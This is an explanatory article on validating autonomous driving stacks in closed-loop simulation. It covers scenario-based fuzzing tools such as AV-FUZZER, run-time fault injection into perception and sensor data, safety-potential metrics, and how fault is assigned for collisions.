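# Testing autonomous driving software in simulation: run-time fault injection and scenario-based testing

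## What is being tested, and where can a tester intervene?

A self-driving vehicle carries cameras, radar and usually lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Its computers run a driving stack, the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. A company needs evidence that the stack drives safely before it lets the vehicle onto public roads without a driver, and road driving supplies that evidence very slowly. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) repeats a calculation for a fleet of one million vehicles, each driving for one hour a day. If people would accept one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the fleet could have one failure per billion hours, and confirming that rate would take several billion hours of test driving. Road tests also expose other people to the stack's mistakes.

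Simulation removes the danger of road testing and most of the waiting. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites more than 15 billion simulated miles at Waymo, the robotaxi company. A tester can intervene outside the simulated car or inside it. Scenario-based testing changes the road situation but not the software. Run-time fault injection corrupts the software's data, computation or timing while it drives, to find out whether the vehicle stays safe.

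### From camera frame to brake command

In a hypothetical case, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a truck. The truck changes lane and reveals a stationary van 50 m ahead, and the car's camera captures a frame that includes the van.

The localisation module works out where the car is by matching sensor readings, including satellite positioning, against a detailed map. In Autoware, an open-source stack, its output goes to both perception and planning. The perception module turns the frame into a description of the surroundings, in which the van is an entry in a list with a position and a speed rather than a patch of pixels. Version 3.0 of Apollo, the open-source stack of the Chinese company Baidu, divides perception between obstacle detection and traffic-light detection.

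The prediction module estimates where each listed object will go over the next few seconds. For a parked van, it predicts no movement. The planning module uses the objects, their expected paths, the car's position and its destination to compute a trajectory, which here stops short of the van. The control module converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) studied Apollo 3.0 and DriveAV, a proprietary stack from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It describes a last step in which a PID controller, a feedback rule that smooths out sudden changes, processes the raw commands before they reach the vehicle. The process then repeats on new data. According to the paper, production stacks do this 60 to 100 times a second, so a car moving at 20 m/s covers between 20 and 33 cm between passes.

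Not every stack has all these interfaces between modules. Zhong and colleagues mention lane-following systems in which a single neural network replaces the modules between sensor input and final commands. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a version 2.0 that adds AI planning next to the rule-based stack, with generators that make candidate trajectories and a selector that checks them and picks one. In release 2.0.0, however, the user still chooses one generator at launch, and the selector does not run. The architecture determines how many places a tester can intervene. Every design has sensor input and final commands, but a tester can corrupt a list of detected objects only where one module passes it to another.

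### Closing the loop

The simulator supplies everything outside the stack. It computes what the cameras and lidar would register and passes that to the stack. It then receives the stack's commands, moves the ego vehicle (the simulated vehicle that the software under test drives) and the other road users, and computes the next sensor readings from their new positions. This is called closed-loop simulation because the stack's commands affect its later inputs. For example, a late brake command leaves the ego vehicle closer to a van ahead, so the van fills more of the next camera frame.

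Replaying a recorded drive lacks this property. Zhong and colleagues point out that a simulation built on a dataset quickly becomes unrealistic when the ego vehicle deviates from the recorded trajectory. In most academic work, the stack runs entirely in a virtual setting, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the real onboard computer but keeps the road and sensors simulated.

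The scenario is what happens on the simulated road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the international vocabulary standard, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, and a scene as a snapshot of all the entities present and the relationships between them. In its example, a pedestrian starts to cross the street while the ego vehicle approaches at a preset speed. The vehicle is expected to slow to a stop and remain stopped until the pedestrian has finished crossing.

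Zhong and colleagues distinguish a logical scenario, which gives ranges (the ego vehicle drives at 10 to 20 m/s), from a concrete scenario, which gives exact values (15 m/s). A simulator can run only a concrete scenario. Testers write the values by hand, sample them or use an algorithm to search for them. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which turns one known failure into a family of related tests, represents a scenario as a map, a mission for the ego vehicle, other actors, puddles and weather.

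Each run also needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the software passed. The oracle in *Bug2Scenario* flags a collision, a red-light violation, a lane invasion or a vehicle that gets stuck. It would miss unsafe behaviour that isn't on this list, such as passing ten centimetres from a cyclist without leaving the lane.

The oracle alone is not enough for an injection test, because a car that crashes with a fault might have crashed without it. Testers therefore also run the same scenario with no fault, called the golden run, and compare the two. Comparing against a fault-free reference is older than self-driving cars. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer's *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* describes an apparatus from Chalmers University of Technology that held a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber. Heavy-ion radiation hit one processor, and the other served as the reference for detecting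 flipped bits.

Driving researchers can also make the comparison between large groups of simulations. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic signals. They compared the odds of a collision in 8,695 simulations with uncorrupted perception output with the odds in 9,661 simulations with corrupted output.

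### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

In the car behind the truck, the fault could be electrical interference flipping one bit in the memory that holds the distance to the van. If the stack stores the distance as a whole number of metres, one flipped bit can turn 50 into 114. The error is that the list of objects now places the van 114 m away. The failure occurs when the car brakes too late and hits the van.

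Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system, because nothing needs the wrong value, a fresh value overwrites it, or a redundant part compensates. An error that disappears before it affects the vehicle's behaviour is said to be masked. Whether something is called a fault or a failure depends on which system is under discussion. When perception passes on the figure of 114 m, the perception module has failed, the planning module has received a fault from outside, and the car as a whole has so far done nothing wrong.

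Faults differ in how long they last, and Nascimento and colleagues give a hardware example of each kind:

- A permanent fault persists until somebody repairs or replaces the part, as with a processor that overheating has damaged.
- A transient fault is temporary and hard to reproduce, as with a bit that electromagnetic interference flips in the sensor data.
- An intermittent fault comes back at irregular intervals while the system otherwise works normally, as with an unstable lidar connection that drops out under certain thermal conditions.

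FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary for automated driving, follows ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, and adds that a typical cause of intermittent faults is a component about to break down. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient hardware faults and for software bugs that nobody can reliably reproduce.

An injection test needs a fault model, which specifies what the tester corrupts, how, when and for how long. To imitate a loose lidar connection, for instance, the tester has to choose how long each dropout lasts and how long to wait between dropouts.

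### Changing the world or changing the software

Fault injection comes from research on dependable computers, in which engineers deliberately damaged signals and memory to test the built-in safeguards. Hsueh and colleagues distinguish compile-time injection, which alters the program before it starts, from run-time injection, in which a timer, a trap or an inserted instruction triggers the fault during execution. Scenario-based testing comes from driving tests in which a team stages a situation with real vehicles.

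A scenario test changes the simulated world and leaves the software intact, while an injection test holds the scenario fixed and changes the software's state. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it and it produces an error. Scenario testing is a search for inputs that activate dormant faults, so any defect it exposes was already in the stack. In an injection test, the tester supplies the fault and observes how the rest of the stack responds.

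A tester can inject faults at many points. Jha and colleagues target the sensor inputs, the vehicle's measurements of its own motion, the stack's internal state (including its model of surrounding objects), and the raw and smoothed commands. Nascimento and colleagues inject faults only where perception passes its results to the planning and control modules. Their experiment therefore works with any sensor or neural network upstream, but it cannot show how often a given perception system would produce such faulty output. Hsueh and colleagues noted a similar limit of fault injection in general, which covers only emulated faults and cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures.

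The distinction between world and software is less clear at the sensors. Nascimento and colleagues describe a rear camera with an obstruction on its lens, such as an insect, after which the software that assembles a 360-degree view showed a giant fly blocking the surroundings. To imitate this incident, a tester could place an insect on the simulated lens, which changes the world, or write a phantom obstacle into the perception output, which changes the software's state. Only the insect on the lens tests whether perception would go wrong.

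An overheated processor or a loose connector can cause a fault without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues class fault injection with attacks and object that most of the time no attacker exists, which is a fair objection to studies of sabotage but not to tests of these faults. Testers can also combine fault injection with scenario-based testing. *FaultGene* (2026) builds hardware faults into generated scenarios and checks their effects on real embedded hardware.

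### How much room is left

A verdict of "collision" or "no collision" hides how close a run came to the other result. Jha and colleagues measure the closeness with two distances. The stopping distance, $d_{\text{stop}}$, is the furthest the vehicle will travel before it comes to a halt under the maximum comfortable deceleration. The safety envelope, $d_{\text{safe}}$, is the furthest it can travel without hitting anything. The safety potential is the difference:

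$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

The vehicle is safe when its safety potential, δ, is above zero both along and across its direction of travel. Jha and colleagues treat lane boundaries as objects, so drifting out of the lane counts as a hazard. They leave out traffic rules, so a car running a red light at an empty junction can still have a high safety potential.

On a straight road, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the invented car can brake at 5 m/s², it needs four seconds and 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the software holds the car's speed until the van appears in its list of objects, then brakes immediately.

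| Invented run | Distance to the van when braking starts | Stopping distance | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van comes into view at 50 m, no fault | 50 m | 40 m | 10 m |
| Scenario test: van comes into view at 38 m | 38 m | 40 m | −2 m |
| Injection test: van at 50 m, but a fault hides it for 0.6 s | 38 m | 40 m | −2 m |

The last two rows match because the car covers 12 m in 0.6 s. The car also hits the van at the same speed in both runs, about 4.5 m/s.

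With the van at 38 m, no software could have stopped this car in time without leaving its lane, so the crash may reflect a physical limit rather than a defect. However, a more cautious stack might have kept a longer gap behind the truck or steered around the van. The result also depends on the car's brakes, since a car that could brake at 8 m/s² would have stopped in 25 m. To decide whether the crash shows a defect, the tester has to judge what a competent driver would have done.

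In the injection test the car had 10 m to spare, and the same stack stopped in time in the golden run, so the crash comes from the fault and the way the stack handled it. At 20 m/s the car covers that margin in 0.5 s, so the software cannot tolerate a longer dropout here. An engineer could, for example, make the car slow down whenever perception output goes missing. The limit depends on the situation as well as the software. At 15 m/s the stopping distance shrinks to 22.5 m, the margin grows to 27.5 m, and the same stack could tolerate a dropout of 1.8 s.

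The 0.6 s dropout is a critical fault as Jha and colleagues define the term, because the safety potential is above zero without it and at or below zero with it. In their example, the ego vehicle is driving on a highway at 33.5 m/s when a human-driven car starts to change lanes in front of it, which reduces the safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The safety potential drops below zero, and even maximum braking cannot prevent the accident. If the same fault had been injected before the lane change, the safety potential would have started at 20 m.

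## How does scenario-based simulation testing work?

### From a description to a verdict

In the highway example, a human-driven car moved into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it, which engineers call a cut-in. A scenario test for cut-ins starts with a description in ordinary words, such as "the ego vehicle drives along a straight road, and a slower car in the next lane moves in front of it." Zhong and colleagues call this a functional scenario. The tester then decides which quantities matter, gives each a range (the logical scenario) and picks one value from each range (the concrete scenario).

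| Invented cut-in test | Range | One concrete test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 15–25 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 8–20 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 10–40 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1–5 s | 2 s |
| Road surface | dry to wet | dry |

Zhong and colleagues sort the parameters that a full test must set into five layers: the road and its surface, fixed equipment such as traffic lights, temporary changes such as a construction site, moving objects and their manoeuvres, and weather and lighting.

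Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², as in the van example, and its stack reacts only once the other car is fully in its lane. The ego vehicle closes in at 8 m/s, so the gap shrinks from 25 m to 9 m during the two-second lane change. Slowing to the other car's speed takes another 6.4 m, which leaves 2.6 m. An oracle that checks only for collisions passes this run. If the lane change takes 2.5 s instead, only 5 m remain when braking begins, and the cars collide. A stack that reacted to the first sideways movement would have had the full 25 m in both runs. The stack recognizes the cut-in too slowly in both runs, but a tester who tried only the two-second lane change would have missed this weakness.

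Testers can write scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that describes the ego vehicle, the other road users and the environment, so that different simulators can run the same test. The cut-in would be a list of vehicles with starting positions and speeds, plus an instruction that the other car changes lane over 2 s when the gap falls to 25 m. Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, also accepts probability distributions. A tester can specify that the gap is uniformly distributed between 10 and 40 m, and Scenic draws a new concrete scenario each time.

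Automated testing tools rarely use either language. Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), found that most of them call the simulator's own programming interface instead. Some tools change the traffic during the test, for example by adding cars in front of the ego vehicle, which fits poorly with a scenario fixed in advance.

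### Choosing which scenarios to run

Ten values for each of the five parameters in the table would make 100,000 concrete scenarios. At 3.6 minutes a run, which is realistic for a detailed simulator, one computer would need 250 days to run them all, so the tester has to choose which ones to simulate.

Engineers can write the tests by hand. For one tool, AutoFuzz, engineers set up five types of situation this way, including lane changes and left turns at traffic lights. Handwritten tests are easy to interpret, but they take a lot of work and cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.

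Replayed recordings of traffic provide realistic behaviour until the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. ScenarioNet, a platform that collects recordings from several public datasets, has supplied such tests. Yang and colleagues report that its developers found that openpilot, an open-source driving system, handled common situations such as lane keeping well. Most recorded traffic is ordinary, so these tests mainly check ordinary driving.

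Random sampling is easy to set up, and if the samples follow the frequencies of real traffic, the results can support an estimate of the failure rate. But dangerous situations are rare in such samples, and Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that the software can pass many random tests without reacting to other traffic. In their example, the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at equal speeds, and they collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 m, the ego vehicle passes even if it ignores the other car, which the researchers call false acceptance. Random routes also miss unusual roads. For example, CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, has only two roundabouts across its ten built-in maps.

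Guided search uses the result of each run to choose the next. It scores how close each scenario came to a crash, then makes small changes to those that came closest. This finds crashes quickly, but the proportion of runs that crash no longer indicates how often the software would crash on a real road. Importance sampling, a statistical method, can correct for this by reweighting the results if the tester knows how common each scenario is in real traffic.

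Testers who search for the hardest cases also tend to assume, perhaps wrongly, that software which passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open driving systems and found that most of them failed some easier versions of tests they had passed.

### AV-FUZZER

A search for crashes needs a score that changes before a crash happens, because nearly every early attempt ends without a crash. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses safety potential, the spare stopping distance, as the score. The tool is a fuzzer, a program that generates many altered test inputs and checks each one for failures. It changes only the manoeuvres of the other vehicles, not the driving stack. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate scenarios and breeds new ones from the better candidates.

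1. AV-FUZZER creates a set of random scenarios. Each one gives every other vehicle a series of manoeuvres: follow the lane, change lane, or adjust speed towards a target between 0 and 41 m/s.
2. It simulates each scenario and measures the safety potential four times per simulated second. The lowest value in the run is the scenario's score.
3. It draws the scenarios for the next generation at random, with better odds for those that had less safety potential. Some weak scenarios survive, which is useful because they may contain a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous in another combination.
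4. It changes the survivors. With a probability of 0.4 it swaps a vehicle, along with its whole series of manoeuvres, between two scenarios, and with a probability of 0.3 it replaces a single manoeuvre. Then it simulates the new set.
5. When a scenario comes close to a crash, AV-FUZZER pauses the main search and spends five generations on close variants of that scenario, with the mutation rate doubled.
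6. When the score stops improving on the average of the last five generations, it restarts. It draws 1,000 random candidates and keeps those whose trajectories differ most from everything it has already tried. It can compare trajectories without running a simulation.

Li, Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 on a freeway and an urban road, running each method for ten hours per road. AV-FUZZER found 13 crash scenarios. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to steer the other vehicles towards a crash, found 5, and random fuzzing found 1. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so AV-FUZZER found its 13 scenarios in about 330 runs.

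The paper reports one count per method and road, with no repeated searches, so the difference between 5 and 1 could be due to chance. The variety of crashes is better evidence. The 13 crashes fell into five types. After 200 hours, adaptive stress testing had found two of these types and random fuzzing had found one.

Two of the five types were cut-ins. In one, a car overtook Apollo, squeezed in front of it and slowed down. Apollo had detected the car while it was still behind but did not anticipate the lane change, much like the slow stack in the invented test. Li, Li and colleagues point to a similar real accident in Fremont, California, in which a Pony.ai test vehicle ran into a Tesla that had cut in. In the other type, a slow car drifted into Apollo's lane. In one run, Apollo estimated the car's speed as zero when it was moving at 4.56 m/s. In another, Apollo predicted the car's path correctly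 but still planned to overtake across that path.

### More types of crash

AV-FUZZER found 13 crashes in its first 20 hours and 46 more in the next 180. The later crashes were all variants of the same five types as the earlier ones, which Li, Li and colleagues took as a sign that the search was saturated.

Later work suggests that AV-FUZZER's search stopped finding new types of collision while Apollo still had other weaknesses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, ran AV-FUZZER on Apollo 7.0 for 1,600 simulations and repeated the experiment three times. It produced 302 collisions on average, but again only five types. Their own method produced 310 collisions of 11 types. This count of five is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the software versions differ and each team sorted the crashes by its own criteria.

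Chen and colleagues argue that a genetic algorithm that scores scenarios by how close they come to a crash produces the same crash over and over, because it keeps breeding from the same few near misses. Their method first breeds scenarios that contain as many conflicts as possible, however far they are from a crash. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same spot within three seconds of each other. The method then takes the scenario with the most conflicts and adjusts the speeds of the vehicles involved until some of them collide. When Chen and colleagues removed the first stage, the number of crash types found fell from 11 to 7. When they also replaced the targeted speed changes with random ones, it fell to 4.

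Another way to get variety is to start from real accidents. Legend, an earlier tool, uses a large language model to turn accident reports into scenarios that a search can vary. On a full city map, it found 11 types of collision, while the conflict method found 13. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their method is better, because Legend might do better with more reports. *Teach-to-Crash* (September 2026) uses a student and a teacher language model to generate crash scenarios in a closed loop. *MoDitector* (2025) searches for crashes caused by errors in a chosen module.

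### Comparing the fuzzers

Papers that introduce a new fuzzer tend to report that it beats older ones, but they use different starting scenarios and oracles. For example, one fuzzer counts the ego vehicle as stuck after 20 seconds and another after 60. Yang and colleagues therefore ran five fuzzers under the same conditions, for about 500 hours in total.

The tests ran in CARLA because the maintainers of LGSVL, the simulator behind the AV-FUZZER results, stopped supporting it in 2022. The tests therefore used a version of AV-FUZZER that other researchers had rewritten for CARLA. They covered Autoware and two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and LMDrive, in which neural networks replace most of the separate modules. Every fuzzer had ten hours per test and started from the same sets of 100 scenarios, two sets on each of two maps. Six shared detectors checked for collisions, speeding, crossing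 lane markings, running red lights, getting stuck and failing to reach the destination. Because of compatibility problems, Autoware ran on only one map, without the red-light detector.

| Average number of distinct violations in ten hours | InterFuser | LMDrive | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 85.0 | 54.0 | 33.0 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 73.3 | 62.8 | 36.0 |
| DriveFuzz | 63.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |
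| AV-FUZZER | 48.5 | 49.3 | 20.5 |
| SAMOTA | 26.8 | 34.5 | 17.5 |

ScenarioFuzz, which uses a neural network to predict which scenarios are risky, came first on two of the three systems and second on the other. TM-Fuzzer, which adds and removes cars around the ego vehicle during the run, came first on InterFuser but third on LMDrive. SAMOTA, which replaces many simulations with a faster approximate model, came last on all three.

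The middle of the ranking is much less certain. TM-Fuzzer found an average of 54 violations in InterFuser on one map and 116 on the other, probably because the second map has multi-lane roads where it can add more traffic. On the first map it did worse than DriveFuzz, contrary to the results in TM-Fuzzer's paper. SAMOTA found 10 violations in LMDrive with one set of starting scenarios and 50 with another set on the same map, although Yang and colleagues generated both sets by the same procedure. A comparison on one map with one starting set could easily have produced a different winner.

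The totals also mix serious and minor events. Lane violations were the most common type of event for all three systems. With InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 176 lane violations, more than any other fuzzer, but only 10 of those runs also contained a collision. TM-Fuzzer found 148, and 29 of those runs also contained a collision.

Yang and colleagues also measured code coverage, the share of the program's lines that a test executes and a standard measure in ordinary software testing. It was almost useless for comparing the five fuzzers, which all executed between 32.40% and 32.45% of InterFuser's code, even though TM-Fuzzer found three times as many violations as SAMOTA. A neural network runs the same lines of code whether it recognises a pedestrian or not. The share of the map that the ego vehicle drove over was more informative, and TM-Fuzzer had the highest figure on InterFuser.

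### Searching for perception mistakes

A score that measures only distance misses some errors. If perception fails to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement, the safety potential does not change, so the search discards the scenario, even though it would have been fatal had the pedestrian been a few metres closer.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool that scores the perception output directly. SimsV compares the list of obstacles that Apollo 7.0 has detected with the simulator's list of actual obstacles. It starts with ten scenes that contain one obstacle each. It then adds, removes, swaps, moves or rotates obstacles, or changes their speed, and keeps a new scene if the score improves. The score is either the average number of undetected obstacles or the number of artificial neurons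 in Apollo's detection networks that the new scene activates and the old one did not.

Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 five-second rounds with camera alone, lidar alone and both together. Even with both sensors, Apollo detected 60% or fewer of the obstacles in half of the rounds. In the median round it detected vehicles in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. The two scores led to different scenes. Activating more neurons did not lead to more undetected obstacles, which is evidence against using neuron activation as a stand-in for danger. The comparison doesn't include random changes, so we can't tell how much either score helped.

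To see whether the perception mistakes mattered, Pham and colleagues let the most worrying rounds continue for up to 45 seconds. They report that 11 led to a bad outcome, although their categories add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. In one collision, Apollo hit a deer that it failed to detect throughout the turn, and it avoided the crash when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer. In another, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. Detection became reliable half a second before the impact, too late to stop. The total is a minimum because the other rounds ended after five seconds.

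### Whose fault was the collision?

A simulator can reliably detect a collision between two vehicles, but a collision does not always show a defect in the software. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the ego vehicle was crossing a junction legally when another car ignored its signal and drove into the ego vehicle's path. They checked 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer had found in InterFuser, 34 of which were collisions, and judged that the ego vehicle was not at fault in 12 of those collisions.

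Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite similar counts from other studies. One manual review attributed 151 of 192 AV-FUZZER accidents to the other vehicles. In a study that placed cars at random and drove them at constant speed, the other cars were responsible for all 1,109 accidents. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a test result a false rejection when the software fails in a situation that it could not have handled within its normal abilities.

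By contrast, Li, Li and colleagues reviewed the crashes in their AV-FUZZER paper and concluded that Apollo was at fault in all of them and could have avoided them. Assigning fault can depend heavily on judgement, however. In one crash, Apollo was following a car that ran into a stationary vehicle and stopped dead. Apollo began to brake 7.3 m away at 41 km/h, when it needed at least 8.75 m to stop. Li, Li and colleagues blame Apollo and suggest that it could have steered into the next lane if that lane was free, but another reviewer could reasonably blame the car in front.

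The ego vehicle may be able to avoid a crash even when another driver is at fault. For example, if a driver runs a red light in full view of the ego vehicle, it may have plenty of time to brake. Zhong and colleagues argue that a system must avoid such accidents if it is to be safer than human drivers. A test oracle that flags only crashes the ego vehicle is to blame for would miss these failures.

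Several methods try to remove unfair tests in advance. Some use a reference driving program to check that at least one safe response exists. Li, Sifakis and colleagues object that finding a safe response can be as hard as building a self-driving system, and that the check rejects any situation the reference program can't handle. They prefer short tests in which the ego vehicle has to give way and the other cars obey the rules. This makes it clear who is at fault, but leaves out drivers who break the rules. The tool DoppelTest has the software under test drive every vehicle, so any collision involves a mistake by that software.

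Yang and colleagues filter the results afterwards. Their filter counts a collision as the ego vehicle's fault if the impact is at its front, but not if it is at its rear. A side collision counts only if the ego vehicle was moving. The filter also ignores lane violations that last less than five seconds and some stops behind slow traffic. In a new ten-hour run, it cut 36 reports to 16 by removing 20 of the 22 false alarms, and it kept all 14 genuine violations.

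The filter would wrongly treat the ego vehicle as not at fault if it braked hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the car behind hit it. The improvement also depends partly on a change in what counts as a lane violation. In the earlier sample of 100, Yang and colleagues accepted all 44 lane violations as genuine, but in the new run they classed 12 of 14 as false alarms because they no longer counted brief crossings.

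### Counting distinct failures

Guided search creates each new scenario by varying an earlier one, so it produces near-duplicates. The raw number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how many defects the software has, and the number left after removing duplicates depends on the rule for removing them.

Yang and colleagues treat two violations as the same if they are of the same kind and happened within 30 m and 10 seconds of each other. This rule is easy to automate, but it ignores the cause, so a single defect, such as misjudging cut-ins, counts as two violations if it appears at two distant junctions. Li, Li and colleagues grouped crashes by trajectory and probable cause. This is closer to what an engineer needs to know, but somebody has to examine every crash.

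The number of accidents found in simulation can be much larger than the number of distinct ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a study of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, 52 of which ended in an accident. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that had no bearing on how the ego vehicle should drive.

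## How are faults injected into driving software while it runs?

A scenario test needs only the driving stack's sensor inputs and output commands, but a fault injection test also needs access to the running software and an exact description of what to corrupt.

### Describing a fault

openpilot, which the company Comma.ai develops, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added a fault injector to its source code. They wanted to imitate adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause a neural network to misread a camera image. A patch on the back of a truck, for example, can make the network overestimate the distance to the truck. The researchers did not show openpilot any patches. They took the size of the errors from earlier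 studies and wrote errors of that size straight into the perception output.

Their fault model has four fields:

| Field | Following-distance fault | Steering fault |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Distance to the vehicle ahead | Desired curvature (how sharply the car should turn) |
| Size of the error | 10 m when the true gap is under 80 m, 15 m under 25 m, 38 m under 20 m | 3% |
| Trigger | The gap falls below 80 m | The car reaches the patch on the road |
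| Duration | While the gap stays below 80 m | While the car is on the patch |

When a truck is 18 m ahead, the injected fault gives openpilot's planner a distance of 56 m, which would be a comfortable gap at the 50 mph used in the tests. With no other safety mechanism switched on, every run with an injected fault ended in an accident. Without faults, 12 of 120 runs did, ten of them in one scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly to a stop.

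The four fields don't specify how many parts of the car receive the corrupted value. Chen, Xiao and colleagues also simulated automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a crash is imminent. When the system had its own distance sensor, it prevented every accident that the following-distance fault would have caused. When it used the corrupted distance, it prevented only 19% of them. Some real cars have a separate sensor for emergency braking and others don't, so the tester has to know which kind of car the test represents.

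### Inserting the fault between two modules

Many driving stacks use a messaging framework such as ROS (Robot Operating System). Each module publishes its results on a named channel, called a topic, and other modules subscribe to the topics they need. A tester can therefore put a small program, or hook, between two modules without rewriting either.

Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, describe a hook of this kind for an autonomous racing car. They rename the topic on which a module publishes. The hook subscribes to the renamed topic and republishes every message under the original name, so the receiving modules need no changes. In pseudocode, a hook that adds 15 m to the distance for two seconds looks like this:

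```
fault = { target:  distance_to_vehicle_ahead
          size:    +15 m
          trigger: true_gap < 25 m
          duration: 2 s }

for each message m from perception:
    if the fault has not started and the trigger holds:
        start = simulation_time
    if the fault has started and simulation_time < start + duration:
        m[target] = m[target] + size
        write the change to the log
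    send m to planning
```

The planning module receives a message in the usual format but with one wrong number. The trigger uses the true gap from the simulator, because the corrupted gap could switch the fault off as soon as it started. The fault's duration is measured in simulated time, because a simulation may run faster or slower than real time. The racing team's simulator, for example, runs up to three times faster.

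Besides adding a constant, the racing hook can delay or stop messages, multiply a value, repeat an old value for a set number of messages, or add random noise. Multiplying by zero imitates a sensor stuck at zero, and a constant offset imitates a motion sensor that starts up with a bias. A scenario file can switch a fault on at a chosen lap and position on the track.

A hook can disturb the stack, for instance by delaying messages. Matos and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* by switching injection off and recording the messages just before and just after their hook. The contents and the message rate were identical.

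### AVFI, Kayotee and later tools

Researchers at the University of Illinois released the first tools of this kind for self-driving software in 2018. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) connected an injector to the CARLA simulator. The driver was a single neural network that had learned to drive by imitation. AVFI could corrupt the network's sensor data, weights (the numbers a network learns in training), output timing and commands. It counted accidents and measured the time between an injection and the first traffic violation, which is the time the system has to detect the error and recover.

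Kayotee, which Illinois researchers developed with NVIDIA, runs a closed-loop simulation and can flip bits directly in the state of the CPU (the general-purpose processor) and the GPU (the graphics processor that usually runs the neural networks). According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it could also trace how errors spread or disappear inside the driving stack, which AVFI could not. In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) applied it to a proprietary NVIDIA stack.

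Later tools include DriveFI, the source of the safety-potential measure, which searches for the faults most likely to cause an accident. Others concentrate on realistic sensor faults or on open-source software. CarFASE connects CARLA to openpilot and can, for example, brighten the camera image. FADE, presented by Tian and colleagues in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), injects camera and lidar faults into Apollo and uses fuzzing to find situations where those faults matter.

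### Sensor data

The earliest point where a tester can inject a fault is the sensor data passing from the simulator to the stack. This requires no access to the stack's source code, and every module runs normally on the bad data.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of bad camera, lidar and radar data into five groups. Hardware faults include dead pixels and weakening lasers, and environmental faults include fog and snow. Calibration faults occur when, for example, vibration knocks a sensor out of alignment. Software faults arise in the sensor's own processing, before the data reaches the driving software. The fifth group covers combinations of the other four.

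The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. The routines imitate how a fault looks in the data without simulating its physical cause. The researchers demonstrate them on recorded drives. Recordings altered this way can help engineers build software that detects sensor faults, but they cannot show whether a fault leads to a crash.

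Matos and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with CARLA and Autoware. Their hook sits in the software that converts CARLA's sensor readings into ROS messages. They injected faults into five data sources:

- the lidar
- the satellite positioning receiver
- the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car turns
- the accelerometer
- the estimate of the car's orientation that the motion sensor supplies

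Each source either stopped sending data or became very noisy. The noise caused errors of 2% to 10% of the distance to each point for the lidar and 5% to 50% of the reading for the gyroscope.

The car drove one urban route. Each fault began at one of five places (the start, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing or a final intersection without signals) and lasted until the end of the run. The golden runs included normal levels of sensor noise, and Autoware completed all 25 of them. The team then ran each of the 50 combinations of source, fault type and starting place once.

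| Data source | Goes silent (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
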